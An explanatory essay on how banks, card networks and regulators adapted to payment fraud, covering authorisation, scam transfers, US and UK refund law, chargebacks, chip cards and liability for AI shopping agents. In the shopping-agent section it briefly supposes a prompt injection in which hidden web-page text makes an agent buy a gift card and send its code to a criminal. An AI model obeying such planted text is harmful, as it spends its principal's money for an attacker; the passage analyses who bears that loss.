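# How quickly institutions adapted to new payment fraud, and what that implies for AI misuse

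## How payment fraud works and how an adaptation lag is measured

Payment fraud is theft through a payment system. A criminal either makes a payment from somebody else's account or deceives the account holder into making it. Since the 1960s, thieves have moved from stolen cards to copied cards, then to card numbers entered on websites, and more recently to persuading victims to send them money. Banks, card networks, courts and regulators responded with new technology and new rules about who pays for the loss. Criminals now use artificial intelligence (AI) to impersonate people and run scams, so it matters how quickly institutions responded to earlier fraud and what made some responses faster, though that speed is hard to measure.

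### One card payment

Suppose a customer buys a £60 pair of shoes in a shop. The shop is the merchant, its bank is the acquirer, and the customer's bank is the issuer. A card network such as Visa or Mastercard carries messages between the two banks and sets the rules they must follow.

The shop's terminal sends the card details to the acquirer, which passes them through the network to the issuer. *Clearing and Settlement of Interbank Card Transactions* (Herbst-Murphy, 2013) lists the automated tests that follow: whether the card is valid, whether the account is open and in good standing, and whether it has enough money or credit. Fraud controls run at several points in the process. This step, called authorisation, returns an approval or refusal within seconds, before any money moves. With most credit cards, the merchant sends its approved sales to the acquirer in a batch, typically at least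 once a day. The network then sorts them by issuer and calculates what each bank owes, and the banks settle.

Each party to a card payment has different information and different ways to stop fraud. The merchant sees the person and the card, and can ask for a PIN or identification and refuse the sale. The issuer doesn't see the buyer, but it knows whether the customer has reported the card missing and whether the purchase fits the customer's habits, and it can decline the payment. The acquirer knows the merchant rather than the buyer and acts mainly through the contract that lets the merchant take cards, while the network acts through its rulebook.

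If the buyer was a thief, the shoes are hard to recover once the thief leaves the shop. The issuer must honour a payment that the merchant and acquirer submitted on time, but a chargeback, the reversal of a disputed payment through the network, can later pass the loss to the merchant. Cardholders rarely bear the loss. *A Chip Off the Old Block or a New Direction* (Cooper and Zywicki, 2017) cites Federal Reserve figures showing that issuers absorbed 58 per cent of US debit card fraud losses in 2015, merchants 39 per cent and consumers 3 per cent.

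### One bank transfer

Now the same customer sends £2,000 to a builder through Faster Payments, the British instant transfer system, which opened in 2008. The customer enters the builder's name, account number and sort code (the number that identifies the bank). The sending bank checks that the money is available and can hold the payment if it suspects fraud. It then submits the payment to the central system, which forwards it to the receiving bank. Under *Faster Payments System Principles* (2026), a guide for banks from the system's operator, Pay.UK, the receiving bank must accept or reject the payment within a few seconds, and the customer learns the result within 15 seconds.

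Once the sending bank has submitted the payment, nobody can revoke or recall it. The payee does not have to wait for the banks to settle with each other, which they normally do three times each banking day. The sending bank therefore has the last good chance to stop a fraudulent transfer, before it submits the payment. It knows its customer's habits, but it cannot hear the phone call in which a stranger poses as the bank's fraud department.

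The receiving bank, by contrast, knows who opened the payee's account and what normally flows through it. It could reject the payment, but under the guide it is expected to check little more than that the account exists and can take money. Each bank sets its own policy on fraud checks. *Pay.UK's work on Certainty of Fate to support A2A retail transactions* (2025) reports that receiving banks rejected 0.2 per cent of immediate payments in 21 months of data. Pay.UK launched Confirmation of Payee in 2020, according to its page *How Faster Payments work*. The service lets the payer compare the name they typed with the name on the account.

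If the receiving bank discovers the fraud after accepting the payment, it can send the money back as a new payment, provided the money is still there. To prevent this, criminals collect the money in a mule account, one that exists to receive and pass on stolen funds, and often move it straight to a second mule account at another bank.

### The types of fraud

The main distinction in payment fraud is who orders the payment. In unauthorised fraud, a criminal pays without the account holder's consent, for example by logging in with a stolen password and transferring £900. In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, the account holder sends the £900, perhaps because a caller posing as the bank has said that the account is under attack and the money must go to a safe one. This second payment passes every identity check because the real customer makes it from their usual phone.

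Card fraud is nearly all unauthorised and is further divided by whether a card is present at the terminal. Card-present fraud includes counterfeit fraud, in which a thief hides a reader on a cash machine, copies the magnetic stripe and uses the duplicate card in a shop. Buying stolen card numbers and using them to order a laptop online is card-not-present fraud.

UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the trade association of British banks, puts the cost of unauthorised fraud in 2025 at £703.4m across 3.8 million cases, or roughly £180 a case. Authorised fraud cost £576.4m across 248,000 cases, or roughly £2,300 a case. Card-not-present fraud came to £423.5m and counterfeit fraud to only £4.7m.

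The categories are somewhat imprecise. Criminals often trick customers into reading out a one-time passcode (the short code that confirms a payment) and use it to shop online. Banks record that as unauthorised card fraud, although the victim took part. APP fraud also covers two different kinds of deception. In the first, the victim means to pay a real builder or tax office, and a criminal diverts the money. In the second, the money goes to the person the victim meant to pay, but that person is a fraudster, such as someone selling a fake investment. A name check can catch the first kind but is nearly useless against the second, which made up about three quarters of British APP losses in 2025.

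### Three lags and their disputed endpoints

The adaptation lag is the time from the first documented criminal use of a method to a lasting fall in the fraud it causes, and it has three parts. The decision lag runs from that first use to the adoption of a binding rule or standard. The rollout lag runs from adoption until the rule covers most payments of the relevant type. The effect lag runs from that point until the fraud rate drops below its level before the wave of fraud. For example, if criminals first copy a card in 2001, the card networks adopt a standard in 2005, most payments follow it by 2008, and fraud falls below its old rate in 2010, the three lags are four, three and two years, and the adaptation lag is nine years.

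The start date of a new fraud is hard to establish because criminals use a method before anyone notices it. At the US craft retailer Michaels, according to Cooper and Zywicki, criminals swapped payment terminals in 80 shops and collected about 2.6 million card numbers over eight months before anyone detected the breach. Scams can take even longer to surface. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study for Britain's Payment Systems Regulator, cites claims data in which victims of investment scams took up to 18 months on average to report them. A start date taken from documents is therefore probably late, which makes the measured lag too short. It could also be too early, making the lag too long, if the first documented case was isolated and the method only became common years later.

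The middle dates are hard to determine because a rule in force may cover few payments. In October 2015 the US card networks made merchants without chip terminals liable for counterfeit fraud. In a Wells Fargo survey of small businesses that July, 29 per cent of merchants planned to upgrade and 21 per cent never intended to. "Most payments" is also ambiguous, because a few big chains can put most card spending through chip terminals while most shops still have none. Firms can also act before a rule takes effect. Britain finalised its duty to refund APP victims in December 2023 and brought it into force in October 2024, and Frontier Economics treats the months between as a transition because banks may have acted early. The effect lag could then be zero or negative.

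The end date depends on what counts as "lasting". British card-not-present losses fell every year from 2018 to 2023, from £506.4m to £360.5m, then rose for two years. An analyst writing in 2023 might reasonably have declared that wave over. For APP fraud, the old level is unknown because UK Finance has no comparable figures from before 2020.

### Why the measure changes the answer

Whether British card fraud got worse between 2021 and 2025 depends on the measure. Losses rose by 13 per cent, from £524.5m to £594.9m. Cases rose by 34 per cent, as criminals took smaller sums from more cards. Losses per amount spent fell by about a tenth, from 6.3 to 5.7 basis points, because spending grew faster than losses (a basis point is one hundredth of one per cent, or 1p per £100). This rate is the best guide to how risky a payment is, and it is used to define the effect lag, but it fell even though the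 number of victims rose.

With scams, the date matters as much as the unit. Frontier Economics assigns each scam to the month in which the victim paid, while UK Finance counts it when the bank closes the claim. The results for APP fraud point in opposite directions:

| Measure | Periods compared | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Value, by date of scam (Frontier Economics) | 2023 and the year from October 2024 | down 21% |
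| Value per £1m transferred, by date of scam (Frontier Economics) | same | £181 to £116, down 36% |
| Scam payments per month, by date of scam (Frontier Economics) | same | 39,600 to 34,700, down 12% |
| Value, by date the claim closed (UK Finance) | 2024 and 2025 | £484.0m to £576.4m, up 19% |

Part of the gap arises because the UK Finance total includes international and business payments, but most of the dispute is about scams that victims report late. To compare like with like, the Frontier value series counts only scams reported within six months. In its reply to the evaluation, UK Finance (2026) objected that this misses much investment and romance fraud, both of which it sees growing. The objection is fair, but the banks' own method counts old scams in the year someone noticed them, so part of the 2025 rise belongs to earlier years. When Frontier Economics rearranged its data by claim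 date and left out investment scams, the two sources broadly agreed. The trend in investment scams since October 2024 therefore remains unknown.

The Payment Systems Regulator's dashboard provides a third series. It counts claims by closing date but excludes payments made before 7 October 2024, according to a note to the regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*. Such a series will tend to understate slow scams in its early quarters and then rise as they come to light, whether or not fraud is increasing.

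### Displacement

The adaptation lag for one type of fraud can end without any fall in total fraud losses, and no choice of date fixes this problem. In an invented example, a country spends £100bn a year by card and loses £50m (5 basis points) to counterfeit fraud and £20m to online card fraud. It introduces chip cards, and some years later counterfeit fraud has fallen to £10m (1 basis point) while online fraud has risen to £60m. If counterfeit fraud cost 2 basis points before the wave, its adaptation lag has ended, but total losses are still £70m. If the average counterfeit case costs £500 and the average online case £125, the number of cases has risen from 260,000 to 500,000.

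Displacement is the movement of fraud to another method, channel or country after a defence is introduced. The example is consistent with displacement but does not prove it. Online fraud might have tripled anyway because people were shopping online more, in which case the chip cards saved £40m a year. Distinguishing displacement from growth that would have happened anyway requires an estimate of online fraud without the chips, which is usually missing.

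It was missing in Britain as well. Losses from APP payments sent abroad, which the refund rule does not cover, rose from £21m in 2023 to £60m in 2025. Losses on payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, also outside the rule, rose from roughly £59m to £153m, though that rise began before the rule existed. Frontier Economics could not say how much of either increase the rule had caused. Its main estimate is that the rule brings a net benefit of £17m to £29m a year. If the rule is assumed to have caused the whole international increase, and also a likely fall in scams not yet reported, the estimate ranges from a £4m loss to an £8m gain.

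### Who pays, who can act, and how much fraud is too much

A party invests in preventing fraud when it bears the loss and can do something to reduce it. Both conditions are necessary. Cardholders who bore every loss would have a strong motive to prevent fraud but few tools for doing so. Receiving banks have good tools against mule accounts, but in Britain they had little financial reason to use them while the loss fell on the victim or the sending bank.

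The refund rule changed that by charging receiving banks half of each refund. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their payments then cut that rate by between 52 and 94 per cent, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23 per cent. This fits the incentive argument, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because firms with extreme rates tend to move back towards the average anyway and the rule reached every firm at once, leaving no comparison group. However, banks also told the evaluators in interviews that the rule had prompted or sped up much of their work.

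Eliminating fraud is not necessarily the right goal. Cooper and Zywicki write the total cost of a payment system as L(c) + f(c), where c is the care taken, L is the loss from fraud and f is the cost of friction. More care lowers L and raises f. The total is lowest where a little more care would reduce fraud losses by exactly as much as it would increase friction costs, and some fraud still remains at that level of care. Friction includes slower checkout. In one 2016 comparison, a chip payment took 13 seconds and a swipe took 6. Friction also includes legitimate payments that the issuer wrongly declines, which are a nuisance for someone with other cards and much worse for someone buying medicine with their only card.

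The same logic applies to dividing fraud prevention between merchants, card networks and issuers. If P is care at the till, N is care in the networks' and issuers' systems, and φ and θ are their unit costs, the system should minimise fraud losses plus the cost of care, L(P, N) + φP + θN. At the minimum, the last pound spent at the till prevents as much fraud as the last pound spent on the networks' and issuers' systems. Cooper and Zywicki assume that card networks find this mix and enforce it by contract, and conclude that there is little sign of market failure. Their conclusion depends heavily on that assumption, but Home Depot and Kroger, two large US retailers, sued the networks in 2016 over their rules for chip debit payments, and Faster Payments has no contractual fraud standard.

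A long lag is not always a failure, since a defence can cost more than the fraud it stops. But each firm weighs only its own costs. In a survey that Frontier Economics cites, 85 per cent of APP victims reported long-term effects, such as distress or lost confidence, which don't appear in any bank's accounts. A bank that counts only its own losses will spend less on prevention than its customers would want.

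## Refund rights and chargebacks

US cardholders bear so little of the cost of fraud because Congress capped their losses in the 1970s, after banks had posted millions of credit cards to people who hadn't asked for them. Bank of America started this in September 1958 with 60,000 households in Fresno, California. It soon expanded across the state, and by 1959 thieves in Los Angeles were shopping with stolen cards. Other banks did the same. In late 1966 Chicago-area banks posted about five million cards, and thieves took some of them straight from letterboxes. Card contracts usually made customers pay for every purchase until the issuer learned that the card was missing, so a household could be billed for a card it had never seen.

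### Three laws in eight years

On 26 October 1970 Congress amended the Truth in Lending Act, the federal law on consumer credit, to ban unsolicited credit cards and limit a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. An issuer can charge even the $50 only if the cardholder had accepted the card and the issuer had explained the liability, provided a way to report a loss and given merchants a way to identify the user. The issuer must also prove that these conditions were met. Congress has never raised the limit, although $50 in 1970 was worth roughly $400 in today's money.

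The decision lag was about eleven years if counted from the Los Angeles thefts of 1959, or four if counted from Chicago. The longer figure fits the definition better, though this was largely a Californian problem before the mid-1960s. The rollout lag was only three months. The limit required no new equipment, so it took effect for every credit card in the country in January 1971. The effect lag is unknown because there seems to be no consistent series of fraud rates from those years. A liability limit also moves losses from customers to banks without necessarily reducing them.

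The Fair Credit Billing Act followed on 28 October 1974. It gives credit card customers 60 days from a statement to dispute an error in writing. The issuer then has two billing cycles (90 days at most) to resolve the dispute, and cannot collect the disputed sum in the meantime. Congress was mainly responding to billing mistakes, so the Act has no true decision lag, but it came 15 years after the same 1959 thefts.

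Neither law covered money taken directly from a bank account. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 10 November 1978 did, and its liability limits took effect 90 days later. The first US cash dispenser had opened in September 1969, so the decision lag was about nine years at most. It was probably shorter, because thieves needed time to learn how to exploit the new systems. Congress had set up a commission on electronic transfers in 1974, when few people used them. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, the trade body for US retail banks, credits the Act with giving customers the confidence to move from cash and cheques to debit cards. That is plausible, though debit cards also spread in countries with weaker protection.

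### One stolen debit card, reported on three different days

Regulation E, which implements the 1978 Act, makes the customer's share of the loss depend on how quickly they report it. A customer who tells the bank within two business days of learning that a card is missing owes at most $50 (eCFR). After that the limit is $500. If the customer also fails to report a theft within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it, there is no limit on their liability for money stolen after the 60 days.

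America's Credit Unions' *Back to Basics* gives the calculation for the $500 tier. With the 60-day rule added, the customer's liability is:

L = min($500, min($50, A) + B) + C

A is the amount the thief takes before the two business days end. B is the amount taken after that, until the report or the end of the 60 days, whichever comes first. C is any amount taken after the 60 days and before the report. The bank can charge the customer for B and C only if it shows that a prompt report would have prevented those thefts.

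Suppose a thief steals a card on Monday 1 June and the customer notices the same day. The thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday. The bank sends a statement on 30 June, so the 60 days end on 29 August. The thief takes another $900 on 5 September.

| Day of report | Taken by then | Customer pays | Bank pays, before any chargeback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 3 June | $100 | $50 | $50 |
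| Friday 5 June | $700 | $500 | $200 |
| Thursday 10 September | $1,600 | $1,400 | $200 |

The June thefts come from an example in the official commentary of the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator. How much the customer owes depends on the order of the thefts as well as their size. According to BankersOnline, a forum for bank compliance staff, if the thief had taken the $600 on Tuesday and the $100 on Thursday, a customer who reported on Friday would owe $150. The two-day period starts when the customer learns of the theft, so somebody who doesn't notice for a week doesn't owe more because of that delay. Under the same CFPB commentary, carelessness such as writing the PIN on the card doesn't raise the limits either.

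In practice, most cardholders pay nothing for unauthorised payments, because the card networks have voluntarily promised zero liability, subject to conditions. The statute still matters when a bank relies on an exception to that promise, and for transfers that don't run over a card network.

### How a chargeback works

Regulation E sets how much the customer owes the bank, and the chargeback procedure determines which business pays the rest. Suppose a customer finds a $300 debit card charge from an online shop for headphones and tells the card issuer that they never ordered the headphones.

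The issuer first gives the complaint a reason code based on what the customer claims, which may not be true. A purchase the customer denies making is coded as fraud, which is 10.4 at Visa and 4837 at Mastercard. If the customer had said the headphones arrived broken, the code would be 13.3 or 4853, and the shop would need different evidence.

The customer usually gets the money back before anyone has established the facts. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Procedures and Consumer Liability Limits for Unauthorized Electronic Fund Transfers*, the bank has 10 business days to investigate, and can extend this to 45 calendar days if it provisionally credits the disputed amount. It can hold back up to $50 of that credit if it has reason to believe a theft took place.

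Meanwhile the issuer sends the chargeback through the network. The shop's payment processor takes the $300 out of the shop's account and returns it to the issuer (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018, *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States*). The shop can accept the loss or contest it with evidence, such as proof of delivery to the cardholder's address, a matching security code, or earlier undisputed orders from the same device. Visa says that since April 2026 merchants have been able to share such evidence with the issuer through a system meant to prevent disputes.

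If the issuer accepts the evidence, the shop gets its money back. If the two sides still disagree after a further exchange, either can ask the network to arbitrate. The network decides based on the documents and charges the loser fees that can reach several hundred dollars, so arbitration over a $300 pair of headphones rarely makes sense. Some chargebacks take more than a year to resolve.

By default, the online merchant bears the loss from card-not-present fraud. For in-person payments, the issuer generally bears it. Since October 2015, however, US merchants without a chip terminal have been liable for counterfeit fraud on chip cards. If a liable merchant has gone bankrupt, its acquirer pays. The outcome of a chargeback doesn't bind the customer, so an issuer that loses one may still owe the customer a refund under Regulation E and have to absorb the loss.

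### Britain's phantom withdrawals

British customers had no comparable right in the 1980s, when withdrawals they denied making began to appear on their statements. The Consumer Credit Act 1974 limited losses on credit cards to £50, but the limit did not cover cash cards that drew on the customer's own balance. In a typical dispute, the bank's records showed that somebody had used the card and the correct PIN. The bank argued that its system was secure and that the customer must therefore have made the withdrawal, lent the card to a relative or been careless with the PIN. The customer could not inspect the system to show otherwise.

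Customers who disputed withdrawals could even be prosecuted. In 1992 John Munden, a police officer in Cambridgeshire, complained to the Halifax Building Society about withdrawals from his account. Prosecutors charged him with attempted fraud, and magistrates convicted him in 1994. A Crown Court overturned the conviction in 1996, after the Halifax refused to let the defence's expert, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, examine its computer systems. By contrast, when Citibank customer Dorothy Judd denied withdrawing $800, a New York court in 1980 believed her over the bank's printouts.

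An official review recommended a legal limit on British customers' losses in 1989. In March 1992 the banks adopted a voluntary code that limited losses to £50 unless the customer had acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. Legal protection for all debit payments came only with the Payment Services Regulations in November 2009. Measured from the complaints of the early 1980s, the decision lag was about ten years for the code and more than 25 for the law. These figures slightly understate the delay in protecting customers, who still had to persuade the bank that they had not been grossly negligent.

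### Did refusing refunds make banks careless?

Anderson argued that British banks had little reason to look for faults in their systems while they could insist the systems were secure and charge the losses to customers. In *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), he collected cases of cash-machine fraud and found that few involved broken codes. Thieves intercepted cards and PINs in the post, or watched customers type a PIN and copied the account number from a discarded receipt. Bank staff made extra cards. Banks could have fixed much of this cheaply. In *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), Anderson added that US banks, which had to prove the customer wrong or pay, spent less on security than British banks but had much less fraud, because they focused on real weaknesses.

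The mechanism is convincing and the cases are detailed, but the comparison between countries is hard to check because a bank that blames the customer doesn't record a fraud. Its published losses therefore look low when it refuses refunds most often. The same bias affects later figures. Murdoch and Anderson, in *Security Protocols and Evidence*, cite a British survey from 2008/09 in which 44 per cent of card fraud victims did not get all their money back. The survey shows that customers were still bearing losses after Britain had moved to chip cards, but not that banks were neglecting security as a result.

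Murdoch and Anderson also suggest that banks tried to keep their own records strong as evidence. In 2002 Barclays told the EU that its contracts treated those records as conclusive except for obvious errors. Under a 2005 draft of the European payments directive, a record of the card's use "shall not, of itself, be sufficient" to prove that the customer had authorised a payment. In the 2007 version this became "not necessarily be sufficient". The change helped banks, but Barclays made its submission three years before the draft, so it is weak evidence of what caused the change.

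The best evidence against Anderson's argument is the history of chip cards. Britain began moving to them in 2002 and had nearly finished by 2006, while the US card networks announced their plans only in 2011 and 2012. If liability for fraud were the main reason banks improve security, US issuers should have moved first. Cooper and Zywicki attribute the delay largely to telecommunications. Because calls in the US were cheap and reliable, terminals could check each payment with the issuer, so a chip that proved the card was genuine added less protection. On this view, US banks invested in security through their networks and fraud-detection systems instead.

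That explanation is consistent with Anderson's central point. A bank that has to refund customers wants to reduce its losses by the cheapest means, which may not be the strongest technology. If it can refuse refunds, it may not even learn how the thieves got in. The response of British receiving banks to the refund rule for scam transfers also supports Anderson's point. But the evidence on chip cards rules out the simpler claim that the country with the strongest refund rights will adopt each new defence first.

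### What refund rights cost

A customer who can reverse a payment by denying it can also falsely deny a payment they made. Merchants call this friendly fraud, though the term also covers honest mistakes, such as when a parent doesn't recognise a child's purchase. Nobody knows how common it is, because false denials look like genuine ones in the records, and many published estimates come from companies that sell chargeback services. *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), published by one such company, Chargeflow, cites a forecast by Mastercard and the research firm Datos Insights that chargebacks of all kinds will cost $36.9bn worldwide in 2026 and $46.1bn in 2029.

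Merchants also pay for fraud that they had little chance of preventing. Hackers stole about 40 million card numbers from the US retailer Target and 56 million from Home Depot. When a thief uses one of those numbers at a small online bookshop, the bookshop normally bears the loss, although it had no part in the breach. The issuer knows the customer's habits, but it has less reason to examine the payment closely when the merchant will pay. Anderson described the same problem with customers bearing the loss.

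Chargeflow reports that Visa's monitoring programme allows action against a merchant in the US or EU once its fraud reports and disputes number at least 1,500 a month and reach 1.5 per cent of its online Visa sales. Merchants that repeatedly exceed these limits can lose the right to take cards, as well as the money from the disputed sales.

The largest gap in refund rights is for transfers that victims make themselves. Regulation E covers transfers that someone else makes without the customer's permission, so a customer who sends $2,000 to a caller posing as the bank usually has no right to a refund. *Statement for the Record* (Rust, 2026) reports that in December 2024 the CFPB sued the operator of Zelle, the main US instant transfer service, and three of its owner banks, alleging failures that had cost customers an estimated $870 million. The CFPB dropped the case in March 2025. Britain's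 refund duty covers many transfers that victims make themselves.

### Purchases by AI shopping agents

A shopping agent is software that picks and buys goods within limits the customer has set, such as "running shoes under $100". All the rules above depend on whether the customer authorised a payment, which makes them hard to apply here, because the customer authorised the agent but may never have seen the purchase. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the US law firm Goodwin, gives the example of an agent that books a flight within every limit it was given but leaves only an hour between planes to clear customs and recheck bags.

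The card networks' 2025 programmes dealt mainly with identity. Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol that October to help merchants tell approved agents from malicious bots. Rules on liability followed in 2026. Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti (2026), in *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*, date Visa's new framework to 18 April. Under the framework's 24 October edition, the agent's provider must verify the customer's identity and consent, and the agent may buy only within the customer's criteria. Yet rule 4.1.23.10 makes the cardholder responsible for whatever the agent does, "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction" (quoted in TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*).

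Visa did not create a separate dispute procedure for agents, so the ordinary reason codes still apply. Mastercard's public rules don't mention agents at all, according to FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, another law firm's analysis. In March 2026 Mastercard announced Verifiable Intent, a tamper-resistant record of the customer's instructions and the resulting purchase, which would help to prove what the customer had asked for without deciding who pays. Chargeflow's account of the usual outcomes gives these defaults:

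| What the customer says | How the agent paid | Who normally bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| "I never authorised this" | Through a network's agent programme, with a verified agent and a substitute card number | Issuer |
| "I never authorised this" | With ordinary card details typed in at checkout | Merchant |
| "It bought the wrong thing" | Either way | Merchant, unless it can show that the order matched the instructions and the listing |
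| Any complaint | In stablecoins (digital tokens tied to a currency), outside the card networks | Customer, with no chargeback available |

These defaults come from existing practice, and they can conflict with Visa's new rule. An issuer that applied rule 4.1.23.10 strictly would reject the first claim if the customer had set up the agent, and Visa has not explained how much weight issuers should give the rule. *Agentic Commerce Liability Is Still Being Written*, from the large payment processor Worldpay, describes the split of liability between merchant, issuer and agent platform as largely unresolved for anything beyond plain fraud.

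The problem is harder when someone deceives the agent. Suppose a fake shop tricks the agent into paying for shoes that never arrive. The customer can still dispute the payment for non-delivery, and if the shop has vanished, its acquirer should bear the loss. But suppose hidden text on a web page makes the agent buy a $100 gift card from an honest shop and send the code to a criminal. The shop delivered what the agent ordered. Read literally, Visa's rule makes the cardholder pay, even though the agent broke the requirement to stay within the customer's criteria. Some new protocols could block this purchase by tying the payment to a signed list of what the customer wanted, but the networks' published rules don't specify who pays if that check fails.

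US law may not help the customer much. Under Regulation E, a customer who gives their card to another person is liable for what that person spends, even beyond the agreed limit, until the customer tells the bank that the person is no longer authorised. Goodwin considers it largely settled that the same rule applies to an AI agent. Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026) treats the question as open, because the CFPB has never said whether software counts as a person under this rule. Chargeflow's view seems safer, particularly for a hijacked agent. The CFPB's commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised if a criminal obtained the card by fraud, and a court would have to decide whether taking control of an agent is equivalent. Credit card customers have somewhat more protection because they can also dispute charges for goods they did not accept, and Goodwin expects the merchant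 to bear the loss in those cases.

The company that built the agent has no chargeback liability under the network rules. Visa can remove the company from the programme, and customers can sue it if the agent exceeds their instructions, but neither remedy gives a customer a quick refund. Murdoch and Anderson argued that whoever designs and maintains a payment system should pay when it fails, and the current rules mostly do the opposite. One way to avoid disputes is to ask the customer to approve each purchase. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026 for some US subscribers, requires a biometric check such as Face ID for every purchase, and the approval covers only the merchant, items, amount and delivery details on the screen. OpenAI plans to add pre-approved purchases, which would again allow disputes over whether the agent followed the customer's instructions.

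Visa wrote its rule early. Fortune (2026) reported in April that relatively few people were using shopping agents. Congress acted in 1970, after years of losses, but it protected the cardholder, whereas Visa's rule holds the cardholder responsible. American Express, by contrast, promised in April 2026 that "in the future" it would protect eligible customers from charges caused by a registered agent's error, if the agent had sent it an authenticated record of what the customer wanted. It had not yet published the detailed terms, and the announcement left open whether American Express would absorb those losses or recover them from merchants.

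## Chip cards and the counterfeit liability shift

Refund rights decided who paid for a copied card but did not make copying harder. To do that, the card industry introduced chips, which follow a standard called EMV, named after Europay, Mastercard and Visa, the companies that developed it in the 1990s. Chips have almost ended counterfeit fraud in Britain and France. The results are much more mixed in the United States, where banks and shops adopted chips about ten years later, largely because parts of the old system stayed in use.

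### How thieves copy a stripe, and why a chip stops them

A magnetic stripe holds unencrypted data, including the card number, and every swipe sends the same data. A thief who reads the stripe once can copy that data onto a blank card, and the issuer receives the same message from the copy as from the original. Thieves can collect card data one card at a time with a hidden reader on a cash machine, or in bulk with malware. The Congressional Research Service's *The EMV Chip Card Transition* (2016) describes programs called RAM scrapers, which copy card data from a shop terminal's memory in the moment before the terminal encrypts it.

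A chip is a tiny computer that holds a secret key. The issuer has the same key, and the chip never sends it to the terminal. When a customer pays £60 for shoes, the terminal gives the chip the amount, the date and a fresh random number. The chip combines these with its key to calculate a code:

code = MAC(key; amount, date, random number)

A message authentication code (MAC) is easy to compute with the key and practically impossible to compute without it. The terminal forwards the code to the issuer, which repeats the calculation and checks that the results match. A thief who records the code cannot reuse it, because the next terminal will generate a different random number, which requires a different code.

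The chip shows that the card is genuine, while the PIN suggests that the person holding it is the owner. A chip without a PIN therefore stops counterfeit cards but not stolen ones. Neither protects online purchases, and a good deal of fraud moved online.

Chips had weaknesses too. Anderson, Bond and Murdoch examined several British cards in *Chip and Spin* (2005) and concluded that they used the cheaper of two available designs. A terminal with no live connection to the bank couldn't tell whether such a card was genuine, so a forged chip could accept any PIN. But thieves usually found it easier to avoid the chip. Banks had left the stripe on the card so that customers could pay in places without chip terminals, and a copied stripe still worked there. A thief could also put the copied data on a card with a deliberately broken chip, so that the terminal read the stripe instead, a process the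 industry calls fallback.

### The US liability rule

Before October 2015, US issuers generally paid for counterfeit fraud in shops. From 1 October 2015 the answer depended on who had adopted the chip:

| | Merchant has a chip terminal | Merchant has no chip terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer has supplied a chip card | Issuer pays | Merchant pays |
| Issuer has supplied only a stripe card | Issuer pays | Issuer pays |

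The rule changed who paid in only one of the four cases, but it gave both banks and shops a reason to act. A bank that issued chip cards no longer paid for counterfeit copies used at shops without chip terminals. Those shops bore the loss instead, but could shift it back to the bank by installing a terminal. Shops without terminals avoided these losses only until banks issued chip cards.

The table covers only counterfeit cards. Hayashi and colleagues explain that the networks set different rules for lost and stolen cards. Visa did not change who bore those losses, while Mastercard, American Express and Discover moved them to whichever side had the weaker security, and ranked a chip with a PIN above a chip without one. The same shop could therefore face different liability for two stolen cards, depending on each card's network.

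Hayashi and colleagues measured the rule's first effects with data from companies that process card payments for merchants. They compared signature-type Visa and Mastercard payments from a year before the rule (October 2013 to September 2014) with those from the year after it took effect. Merchants' losses from card-present fraud rose from 1.0 to 6.9 basis points. After the change, merchants lost 9.24 basis points on stripe payments and 0.02 on chip payments. This gap shows how much a merchant could save by installing a chip terminal, but not how well chips prevent fraud, because issuers pay for most fraud on chip payments and their losses are missing from the data.

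The saving varied widely between types of business. Department stores lost 25.4 basis points on stripe payments, and restaurants lost 3.0. A department store with $10 million of stripe sales would lose about $25,000 a year, enough to buy 25 terminals at $1,000 each. A café with $200,000 of stripe sales would lose $60 a year and might reasonably keep its old terminal. By value, chip payments made up 46 per cent of card-present payments at grocery stores and 32 per cent at department stores, but only 13 per cent at restaurants. This pattern fits Cooper and Zywicki's argument that a liability shift is better than a mandate, since each merchant knows its own risk and can choose not to upgrade if the terminal costs more than the fraud. The pattern doesn't prove their argument, because payment processors may also have given large chains priority.

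Their argument leaves out the harm to other people. As long as some shops can read only stripes, banks have a reason to keep stripes on every card, including those of customers who never visit those shops. Keeping its old terminal costs the café almost nothing, but it helps keep copied cards useful to thieves.

### When France, Britain and the United States switched

France started long before the others. King (2019), in *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment*, dates France's first chip tests to the 1980s and says that all French banks were issuing chip cards by 1994, before the international standard, EMV, was ready. In 2003 France announced a move to EMV cards with PINs, and it finished the move by the end of 2006.

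Sources date the start of the British rollout from 2002 to 2004, perhaps because some count from the preparations and others from the first large deliveries of cards. The later dates are more certain. According to Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN hits credit card fraud says APACS*, the scheme began operating on 1 January 2005 and became compulsory in shops equipped for it on 14 February 2006. (APACS was then the British payments association.) The change was nearly complete by the end of 2006.

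The card networks announced the US liability shift in 2011 and 2012. Mastercard applied it to cash machines one year after shops, and Visa two years after. Fuel pumps took longest. Their original deadline was October 2017, according to American Banker's *Gas stations get reprieve on EMV deadline from Visa*, but the networks moved it to October 2020 because suitable equipment wasn't ready. During the pandemic, Visa (2020) postponed its deadline again, to 17 April 2021. The other three large networks chose 16 April, according to FUELIowa's *EMA Requests Card Networks to Extend Upcoming EMV Liability Shift Deadline*. Fuel retailers asked for a further delay to October 2021 because installers were booked until after the summer, but the networks kept the April dates. Some later accounts still give October 2020 as the deadline.

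Nobody knows when a thief first copied a card's magnetic stripe, so we can only give a minimum for the decision lag. Ross Anderson had documented forged British cash cards by 1993, so the lag was at least nine years in Britain and at least 18 in the United States. The rollout lag was roughly two to four years in Britain and probably six or seven in the United States, if chips passed half of card-present payments there around 2018.

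### Why the United States took so long

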